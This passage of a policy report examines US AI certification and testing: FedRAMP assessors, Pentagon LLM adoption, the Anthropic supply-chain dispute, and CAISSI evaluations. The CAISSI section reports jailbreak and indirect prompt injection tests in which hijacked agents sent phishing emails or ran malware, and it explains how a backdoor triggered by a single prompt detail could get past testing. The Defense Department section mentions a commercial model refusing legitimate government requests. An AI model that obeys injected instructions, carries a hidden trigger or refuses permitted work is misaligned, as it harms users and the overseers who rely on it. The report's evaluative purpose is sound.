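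A2LA then reviews each firm every year and reassesses it fully every two years. FedRAMP (2026) also requires assessors to complete at least two assessments every two years and bars them from assessing a service within two years of advising the vendor on it.

An assessor loses its FedRAMP recognition immediately if its accreditation lapses. If an assessor takes more than 75 days to correct problems that A2LA has found, FedRAMP publicly lists it as "in remediation" and requires a plan to correct them. FedRAMP can also revoke recognition if an assessor uses unqualified staff or breaks the rule on advising, and a second revocation is permanent.

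It is unclear whether any firm has lost its status this way. In the best-documented disciplinary case, FedRAMP put the assessor Kratos on a corrective action plan, for reasons explained below. FedRAMP's *Kratos* page still lists the firm as an assessor, with 50 assessments since 2012.

These rules are the main reason to call the assessors third parties under ISO/IEC's definition. A FedRAMP vendor chooses and pays its assessor, but it does not set the standard, accredit the assessor or make the final decision.

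### What an assessment costs

Eight vendors gave GAO estimates of their spending on FedRAMP between 2020 and 2022, ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million. The estimates varied partly because the vendors counted different things. One vendor's figure of about $367,000 covered only the assessor. In an older sample of four vendors, Federal Times (2016) reported average spending of $500,000 on third-party assessment, $1.1 million on engineering, and $1 million a year on monitoring afterwards. Sponsoring agencies also have costs, and most of their estimates to GAO were between $69,000 and $400,000 per service.

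FedRAMP does not know what assessors charge, although the law requires it to review these costs regularly. In January 2026, its *RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* proposed that vendors report both the fees and the hours of work. Commenters objected that the figures were confidential business information, and some warned that companies might falsify them. A month later, *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026) announced that FedRAMP was dropping the proposal and accepted that the price was a private matter between the vendor and the assessor.

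This was probably a mistake. Fees vary with the size of the product, as the commenters said, so a single low price proves little. But if one firm regularly spent a third of the hours its competitors spent on similar products, FedRAMP would have good reason to look at its work more closely.

### FedRAMP 20x

In March 2025 GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, a reform that aims to cut approval times by up to half. Under the older rules, vendors mostly described their security in writing. Under 20x they report on "Key Security Indicators", which measure results, and their own systems produce much of the evidence automatically. For example, a vendor that might once have written a paragraph about requiring two-step login and attached a screenshot could now supply a regularly updated count of the accounts that have it switched on.

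GSA (2025) announced in August 2025 that FedRAMP would prioritise chatbots meant for routine use by federal workers, if they could meet the pilot requirements within two months. ChatGPT Enterprise joined the priority list on 2 September. FedRAMP cited the product's separation of customers' data, its required features for large organisations, and demand for it at more than five major agencies, but not the quality of its answers.

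OpenAI planned to get authorisation at the low level by early November 2025. It announced its moderate authorisation on 27 April 2026, almost eight months after it joined the list (OpenAI, 2026).

FedRAMP published its final 20x rules in June 2026. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that Perplexity was the first company to earn a full Class C certification under these rules. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for Government hold certifications from the pilot, and nearly 100 other products, including some from Anthropic, have started the process. *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification* (Bennet, 2026) reports that FedRAMP will close the older agency-sponsored route in June 2027.

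The reform also changes the assessor's job. FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* explains that the law now calls for the programme itself to assess services, with help from outside firms. Assessors therefore no longer recommend whether to certify a product. Instead, FedRAMP asks them to determine whether the vendor took the measures it documented and whether those measures work. If a vendor says it deletes users' prompts after 30 days, the assessor would first check that the deletion setting exists and then look for prompts more than 30 days old.

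Assessors also no longer write a separate report. They give their findings to the vendor, which keeps them in its own security record, and they must check that the vendor has not changed their meaning. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* adds that assessors must take part in the programme's review and explain their concerns there. They may give the vendor general advice during the assessment, as long as they don't tell it how to pass.

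On balance, this probably makes the assessors harder to influence. A vendor can no longer press for a favourable recommendation, and a measurement leaves less room for generous interpretation than a written description. But the vendor builds the systems that produce the measurements, so a careless assessor could approve numbers that nobody has checked. FedRAMP maintains that collaboration does not weaken independence if assessors keep enough distance to challenge the vendor. However, the vendor can still replace them.

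### When the model changes

A vendor may replace the model inside a certified product several times a year. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes by their effect on security, and the vendor makes the first judgment about which category applies.

| Type of change | Example | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Ordinary software patches | No formal notice |
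| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service, if federal data does not reach any new service | Notify agencies within 10 business days afterwards |
| Transformative | Adding an AI feature that trains on federal data | Notify agencies 30 and 10 business days before, and again afterwards |
| Change of class | Moving from Class B to Class C | Get a new assessment |

FedRAMP recommends that vendors bring in an assessor before a transformative change if the security decisions need human judgment. It makes no such recommendation for adaptive changes, and stated in its 2025 draft guidance that vendors need not consult an assessor about them.

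OpenAI's product, for example, gave agencies access to GPT-5.5 when it was authorised in April 2026, and the company promised to add features through FedRAMP's change process. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported on 4 August that the newer GPT-5.6 models were available through the same authorised product, only weeks after one of them had been involved in an autonomous digital attack.

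Under the 2026 rules, such an update would probably count as an adaptive change. OpenAI did not yet have to follow those rules in August, but the pilot's rules also let vendors make most significant changes without advance approval. FedRAMP expected agencies to account for this risk when they authorised a service.

This makes sense if the only question is whether federal data is safe. A new model on the same servers, behind the same login, doesn't expose the data to anyone new. Requiring a full assessment for each new model would also leave agencies using old models for months.

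However, an agency may have chosen the product because of how the old model behaved. Its tests of GPT-5.5 do not apply to GPT-5.6, and staff could be using the new model for two weeks before the agency receives notice. The seven-day notice in GSA's contract clause covers only changes that make a product noticeably worse.

The category may be too lenient even for security, because it depends on where federal data goes, regardless of what the model can do. A model that is much better at breaking into computers could be a bigger risk than its predecessor when an agency connects it to internal systems, even if the data follows the same path. FedRAMP could treat a large jump in a model's hacking ability as a transformative change, which would give agencies six weeks to run their own tests.

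### What certification leaves out

FedRAMP certification concerns the security of the service. New York's chatbot told employers that they could take their workers' tips, and a chatbot could pass every FedRAMP check and still give the same advice. The assessor also does not test whether the model treats speakers of different dialects equally or refuses dangerous requests.

According to Elevate Consult, a consultancy, FedRAMP's classes reflect the scope and depth of the material that vendors submit for assessment, so a higher class is not a quality score, even for security.

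This is a reasonable division of labour, since people who are good at checking encryption may know nothing about benefits law. But buyers may treat the certificate as a general endorsement, and Perplexity's announcement encouraged this a little. Will quotes the company's commitment to "putting accurate SI in the hands of" public servants. The company then called the certification "another step in that commitment", although nobody had certified the accuracy of its answers.

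### The Microsoft case and the quality of assessors

The most serious test of the vendor-pays arrangement involved GCC High, a Microsoft cloud product that handles sensitive government data. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026), a ProPublica investigation, reported that FedRAMP approved the product despite years of concern among its own reviewers. Microsoft had not fully explained how it protected data moving between its servers. In late 2024 the reviewers wrote that they lacked confidence in assessing the product's overall security. FedRAMP attached what ProPublica called a "buyer beware" notice to the approval (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security*).

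*The Federal Government Just Told You Its Cloud Security Process Is Broken*, an account by the security company Kiteworks, reports that both of Microsoft's assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP in 2020 that they could not get the information they needed, but left this out of their official reports. FedRAMP eventually put Kratos on a corrective action plan for not pushing back hard enough against Microsoft. In a statement to ProPublica, Kratos said its work determines whether security controls "are documented accurately", but it did not say whether Microsoft's were.

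The assessors were willing to tell the government the truth, but not in the document that their client would read and agencies would rely on. Fear of losing the client is an obvious explanation, though the published accounts do not prove it. The new rules address part of this by requiring assessors to tell agencies, in a written summary, where evidence was missing or in dispute. They would not have fixed the other problem, which is that FedRAMP knew about the gaps and approved the product anyway. It could have done the same if taxpayers had paid the assessors.

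There is less evidence about the typical quality of assessments. Three of the 13 vendors in GAO's 2024 review reported problems with assessors. Some said assessors interpreted the requirements inconsistently, and one had struggled to find a firm that suited its priorities and budget. Vendors have more reason to complain about a strict assessor than a lenient one. FedRAMP responded with new training in August 2023 and a plan to check whether firms were using qualified staff. Those steps should help, but a qualified assessor can still be lenient with a client.

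Agencies could catch some of what assessors miss, since their vendors send them regular security reports. GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026) examined eight cloud systems at four agencies and found that the agencies had fully monitored only three of the systems. They did not always review the vendors' reports. The sample is too small to represent the whole government, but an agency that does not review security reports may also miss a notice that its chatbot has a new model.

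## The US Defense Department: fast adoption and disputed testing

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, got most of its staff using LLMs within a year. It also has a long tradition of independent testing, and one of its offices was created by Congress to check weapons separately from the people buying them. In 2026 the department declared Anthropic, one of its main AI suppliers, a security risk, and two courts disagreed about whether it had good grounds.

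### From four contracts to 2 million users

In July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the dispute described below. The department cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret projects after 18 months of vetting, and Claude received FedRAMP High authorisation in June 2025.

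Most staff know LLMs through GenAI.mil, a chat platform that the department launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. It grew from 80,000 users at launch to 1.5 million by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*) and had almost 1.7 million in early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The latest figure, from September, is more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

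These numbers may not all measure the same thing. Constantin calls the 1.5 million "daily users", which would be a remarkable share of a workforce of about 3 million, while other reports just call them users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, gives 3 million as the number of people with access to the platform. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the platform in February as already "used by" 3 million, about twice the number of users reported four months later.

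ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). OpenAI had expected to launch ChatGPT there in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). The department approved ChatGPT after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Staff may use it with "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret (Oliverio, 2026, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*).

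Security testing, such as FedRAMP certification, mainly concerns the safety of data, but accuracy also matters, even in some everyday uses. Officials have boasted of using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). Congress relies on such reports to oversee the department, so an invented figure in one could mislead lawmakers.

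There seems to be no public count of people using LLMs for classified work. Anthropic supplied "Claude Gov" models to national security users, under terms that allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The public therefore knows less about the uses where an error could do the most harm than about the department's use of LLMs for office work.

### How the military normally tests a system

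Military equipment usually goes through two kinds of test. In the first, developmental testing, the programme buying the equipment works with the manufacturer to check whether the equipment meets its specification, while there is still time to change the design. For a new radio, engineers might measure its range and battery life.

Operational testing comes later and determines whether ordinary troops can do their jobs with the equipment in realistic conditions. Soldiers might carry the radio through mud for three days while another unit tries to jam it. A test organisation separate from the buying programme runs these trials. For major programmes, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approves the test plans and reports the results to the defence secretary and Congress. Congress created this office in 1983, partly because programme managers had an interest in good results.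 A major weapon normally can't go into full production until it completes operational testing.

The department is the buyer, so even DOT&E's testing is second-party under ISO/IEC's definitions. But DOT&E's director does not work for the programme manager, and a report that also goes to Congress is harder to suppress.

The same two stages would suit an LLM that summarises intelligence reports. Developers and programme staff could first check its summaries against reports with known contents. Testers could then give it to analysts at the end of a night shift, feed it contradictory reports, and count how many of its errors the analysts catch. The second test would measure how well the analysts work with the model, which benchmarks cannot do because they test the model alone.

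Commercial LLMs can miss these steps. DefenseScoop reported after the July 2025 awards that experimental uses and research projects may not require testing or a risk assessment. Those awards were for prototypes, and OpenAI called its own a pilot programme. The law on operational testing also centres on the decision to mass-produce a weapon, which a chatbot subscription doesn't involve.

The exemption makes sense for real experiments. A team shouldn't need a two-year test programme before giving a model to 20 analysts to find out what it is good for. The exemption becomes a problem when an experiment grows into a tool people use every day and nobody goes back to do the tests. It is unclear whether GenAI.mil has ever had an operational test.

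### The case for independent testing and the case for speed

In May 2025, two months before the awards, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people. He argued that the office did redundant work, which the law did not require and which slowed the delivery of new equipment. Since then the department has signed the four AI agreements and built a platform with 2 million weekly users. It is uncertain how much attention the smaller office can give to LLMs, since it still has to oversee tests of ships, aircraft and missiles.

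Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told DefenseScoop that the cut "speaks for itself". She specialises in the safety of AI in autonomous weapons. She said an independent assessment of the supplier's claims has always been a core requirement for other systems that can kill people when they fail. The assessor confirms that nobody has compromised any part of the system and that it is fit for its intended use.

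Khlaaf thought the four awards had come too quickly for such an assessment. Based on published evaluation results, she expected the companies' models to fail the usual defence thresholds for critical uses. She also considers commercial models riskier than models built for military purposes.

Her main example was Grok, which had recently generated praise for Adolf Hitler after xAI changed its standing instructions. She argued that if a company can shift the views in a model's output with a small edit, then companies, and perhaps adversaries, have too much control over military systems that depend on the model. The incident involved the public version of Grok, and a copy on a military network might not receive the same edit. Still, the incident shows how much a model's behaviour can change without new training.

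The department justifies fast adoption mainly by pointing to rivals. Graham reports that the department's top AI officer answered calls to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth promised to replace "utopian idealism" about responsible AI with "hard-nosed realism". There is also a practical argument for speed. Developers replace their models every few months, so a model that took two years to test would be obsolete by the time it was approved.

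That is a good argument for faster tests, and for skipping elaborate ones when the model only drafts emails, but a weak one for having fewer testers. If models change every few months, the department needs to test more often. Rivals gain no advantage when an American analyst discovers before a crisis that the software invents details.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The department wanted the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

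Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave practical as well as moral reasons. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, he wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also believed that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. For example, an LLM might combine millions of individually harmless records into a profile of everyone who attended a protest.

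The department objected to a supplier setting these limits at all. In January Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms in every AI contract. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a court brief supporting the department, later defended this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that commanders face too much uncertainty if a vendor they depend on reserves control over lawful uses.

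On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing up to six months for departments that needed to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. GSA quickly took Claude off USAi, and other civilian agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and Veterans Affairs, quickly began cutting it off.

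Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March. It filed in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws.

| | Federal district court, Northern California | Federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | Older law on national security systems | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
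| First decision | Suspended the measures, 26 March | Refused to suspend the label, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the department, 25 September (2–1) |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic requested a rehearing, 13 October |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that the department had skipped legally required steps. The department conceded that it had no legal basis for the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) noted that the government would probably appeal.

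The D.C. Circuit, however, upheld the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's opinions on regulation.

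The difference between the laws may partly explain this. The older law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", a word that Judge Lin thought did not fit a company arguing openly about a contract. The 2018 law covers manipulation by any person. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the D.C. Circuit for relying on a dictionary to interpret key parts of that law, when Congress's words suggest it had other threats in mind.

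The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the military and its contractors barred from using Claude, but civilian agencies can again buy it through GSA. Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

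The outcome also matters to other suppliers. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. CCIA, an industry association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). A company that fears such punishment may also hesitate to tell the department about its model's weaknesses.

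### What evidence the decision rested on

The department's written case was a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March, one working day after Hegseth announced the result. Michael was also the official negotiating with Anthropic. The department's regulations assign this kind of risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence.

Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned that the model could "drift" as Anthropic added new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

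These claims did not hold up well before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The department did not dispute that Anthropic has no access to Claude once it runs on military systems. A deployed model also stays unchanged until someone replaces it. The department then argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. It conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left trust in the company as the only difference.

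A poisoned update is possible in principle, and ordinary testing might miss it. If a developer trained a model to give false answers only when a prompt mentions a particular port, thirty thousand test questions that never mention the port would not reveal the problem. But Google, OpenAI or xAI could do this too, so the risk is a reason to examine every supplier's updates more closely.

The department already had some means of doing so. Before it approves a new Claude model for use, its testers and outside cloud companies check the model's security and give it prompts that imitate real work. They compare its answers with earlier results and with human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. This account comes from Anthropic's head of public sector work, but the department also relied on it. In its record, the department did not discuss these tests or explain why they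 would not be enough.

According to Stanciuc, the D.C. Circuit pointed more concretely to occasions when restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. In one known incident, the ordinary commercial version refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A refusal during a military operation could be much more serious.

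The department could also easily measure refusals by giving Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok the same thousand realistic military tasks and counting how often each one refuses. Judge Lin mentions no such comparison in her description of the department's evidence. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" by Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

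The department may choose its own suppliers, as Judge Lin acknowledged, and a disagreement over contract terms is a good enough reason to choose a different one. But the designation was a poor assessment of risk. It rested mainly on officials' distrust of Anthropic, which they do not seem to have checked against the department's own test results.

### The October 2026 purchasing guidance

The department has since given its buyers more detailed instructions on a different risk. On 20 October 2026 John Tenaglia, who heads its contracting policy, sent them guidance on the "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" principles in Trump's 2025 order. OMB's memorandum M-26-04 applies those principles across government.

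*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates that come with the guidance. Officials use the first to record how much information a purchase requires. The second lists the documents vendors should submit with their bids to show that they comply, and the third provides wording for the contract. Compliance with the principles is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the wording to the risk of what it is buying.

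The department must obtain enough information to judge whether a model complies. The guidance allows for the fact that a reseller can usually provide less information than a company close to the original developer. This is realistic, but the department may therefore know least about the models it buys through resellers.

The truth-seeking principle, which also requires LLMs to acknowledge uncertainty, could be useful to the military. If a drone operator's report does not make clear whether a truck is carrying soldiers or farm workers, an LLM summarising it should leave the question open. A vendor's documents can explain how the developer trained the model to express uncertainty. The department would have to run its own test to find out whether the model does so with real drone reports.

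## The US federal testing centre and the classified test programme

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, is the US government's main centre for testing frontier models. Developers voluntarily let it test their models, sometimes before release. In June 2026 President Trump ordered security agencies to build a separate, classified programme for testing how well models can hack, and officials told the centre to stop publishing its reports. It began publishing again in July, but the individual models it has reported on since then all seem to be Chinese.

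### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts that Biden had just issued an executive order requiring developers to notify the government when they trained very large models. The institute had no power to impose requirements. It wrote guidelines on managing AI risks and tested models whose developers agreed. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, far less than the cost of training a frontier model.

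Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. Lutnick wanted it to be the industry's main contact in government and to favour voluntary standards over regulation. The centre's priorities changed more than its methods. It continued to test for risks such as hacking and chemical weapons, and began examining foreign models, including for backdoors and propaganda.

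The centre got its current name in autumn 2026, when the federal government replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). The renaming does not seem to have changed the centre's work.

There seem to be no reliable public figures for the centre's current staff or budget, so it is hard to judge how thoroughly it can test models, especially now that several developers release new ones every few months.

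The centre also has a weaker legal position than some other federal testers. Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office and GAO, whereas one commerce secretary set up the AI Safety Institute and another remade it as the centre, both without a new law. The centre therefore depends heavily on the goodwill of whoever is in office.

### How the centre gets access

The centre cannot force a company to hand over a model, so it relies on agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024 and promised access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart, AISI, tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results soon afterwards.

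By May 2026, five laboratories reportedly had agreements with the centre, which had completed more than 40 evaluations. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) describes all of these evaluations as published, but NIST's website lists only a handful of model reports, so most were presumably private.

Agreements with developers can give the centre more access to a model than ordinary customers get. Developers add filters that block dangerous requests, and a tester who gets only refusals learns little about what the model could do without the filters. For some of its hacking tests, the centre has used American models with these filters switched off.

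Private testing can get problems fixed quickly. In 2025 the centre's red team found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI reported that it fixed the flaws within one business day.

The drawback is that a developer can withdraw. If the centre published a report that led a company to lose a large contract, the company might offer less access next time. There is no sign that this risk has influenced any of the centre's findings, but outsiders could not easily tell, because they don't see most of the reports.

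The centre also signs cooperative research and development agreements, under which a federal laboratory and an outside organisation work on a project together. It has agreements with the company Scale AI and with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for analysing data without seeing it directly. By law, the laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but cannot pay its partner, so the government gets a test cheaply and the partner needs a reason other than payment to take part.

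In March 2026 the centre made a third kind of agreement, with another agency. It agreed to help GSA evaluate models for USAi, the shared platform where agencies try out AI products. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes plans for guidelines on testing models before deployment and tools for measuring how well they then perform federal employees' tasks. Agencies will still have to test their own uses, but this is probably the centre's most useful work for ordinary agencies, since most of its published tests concern hacking, weapons or Chinese competition.

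### The DeepSeek evaluation

In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. DeepSeek releases its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so the centre did not need the company's permission to test the models.

The centre tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against leading American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The American models did better on most tasks, with the widest gaps in software engineering and hacking. DeepSeek's models were also more expensive to use than they were reputed to be, and one American model matched the best of them at about a third less cost.

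The testers also checked security by sending the models plainly malicious requests, worded with a common jailbreaking technique (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards). NIST (2025) reported that R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Another test covered agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. The testers tried to hijack the agents by hiding instructions in the material they were processing, a technique called indirect prompt injection. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those running on the American models. Some sent phishing emails or ran malware, though only on simulated systems.

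The gap between 94% and 8% is too large to be due to sampling error, but it shows only how the models handled one technique, and attackers can choose others. GAO later obtained dangerous information from all four leading American assistants, so the 8% is little reassurance. The finding matters most to businesses that want to build products on DeepSeek's models, and less for stopping determined criminals, who can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

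The centre also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. This is worth measuring, since a model that misstates the history of Taiwan would be unreliable for research. But the ratio does not give the underlying rate, so DeepSeek's could still be low. A benchmark built around one government's narratives also cannot show whether a model favours another government's.

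The evaluation suited the administration, which wanted companies to choose American AI. This may help explain why the report was public when most of the centre's work was not, though it is no reason to doubt the measurements.

### Putting models on one scale

The centre has since tested several more Chinese models. NIST found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the centre tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

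To express a gap in months, the centre has to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. A simple average would be misleading, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and not every model takes every test. The centre uses a method inspired by item response theory, which exam designers developed to compare students who sat different papers. The method estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together, on one scale. On the centre's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If a is a model's ability and d is a task's difficulty, a simple formula with this property is

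odds of success = 10^((a − d)/400)

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A model whose ability is 400 points above the difficulty has odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance of success. The centre then looks up when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score.

"Eight months behind" is easy to understand, but the figure depends on which benchmarks went into the score. An agency that wants a model to translate letters would learn little from a score based on programming and mathematics tests.

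### DualChem and the questions models should not answer

The centre's work with Scale AI produced its first benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026. It tests how models handle chemistry questions that have both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject and that a Scale researcher worked on the benchmark with the centre.

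Most earlier benchmarks in this area used openly harmful requests, such as how to make nerve gas, which a model can learn to refuse fairly easily. DualChem has 600 questions that are more ambiguous, on subjects such as designing and synthesising molecules. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave the example of protein synthesis, where the same process can produce a good material or a bad one.

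Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They typically got around half the questions right, and the best reached about 67%. The models often rated the danger of a question differently from the experts. Even when a model recognised that a question could have a harmful use, it usually answered.

Answering a question that has a legitimate use may be the right choice, since most people who ask about protein synthesis are students or scientists. The bigger problem is that the models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, contrary to what researchers expected. The models could apparently identify a danger without taking it into account when deciding whether to answer.

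The 67% accuracy figure is also ambiguous, because higher accuracy makes a model more useful to poisoners as well as to legitimate chemists. A government would want to see accuracy and refusals together for the most dangerous questions.

Scale has kept the questions secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning their scores rise without a matching improvement in ability. This is a good reason to withhold the questions, but the company could still publish the overall results.

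Scale sells testing systems to governments and companies, and Fenkell told FedScoop that it could "easily" build similar tests in any other domain the government cares about. DualChem is therefore partly an advertisement. Scale also sells training data to developers, and Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of the company in 2025. These interests don't mean the questions are bad, but the government should have people who can check the benchmark themselves, and it should not depend on Scale alone to run or update it.

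### Measuring what a model adds

A benchmark like DualChem measures a model's answers but doesn't directly measure "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. A correct answer gives little uplift if the same information is on the first page of a web search, and a partly wrong answer can give a lot if it helps a beginner past the step where most get stuck.

Researchers usually measure uplift by recruiting people with similar knowledge, assigning them at random to two groups, and giving both groups the same task. One group can use the model and the other can use only the internet. The uplift is the difference in how well the groups do.

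These experiments are expensive and easy to get wrong. Suppose 8 of 40 beginners (20%) succeed without the model, and 12 of another 40 (30%) succeed with it. With groups this small, the margin of error on the 10-point difference is about 19 percentage points either way, so the model might have helped a great deal or not at all. Larger groups cost more, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the researchers finish.

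There is also no agreement on when a difference is large enough to worry about, so common methods would help. In November 2026 the centre published a draft guide to measuring uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

NIST has also started a broader testing service, AI Technology Evaluation. Announced in July 2026, it will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). If developers cannot see the data beforehand, it will be harder for models to score well by memorising it. The grades could be valuable to agencies if the selected areas include the kind of work agencies do.

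### What Executive Order 14409 requires

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find weaknesses in software and build working attacks on them without human help. The company at first gave it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems. Trump responded to this kind of capability on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

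Much of the order concerns defence against hackers. Agencies must strengthen their own networks, and the Treasury must form a clearinghouse with industry to find and repair software flaws. The cybersecurity agency CISA must help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get better security tools, which may include advanced models. The attorney general must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

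Section 3, which covers testing, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a programme in consultation with several officials, including the director of NIST.

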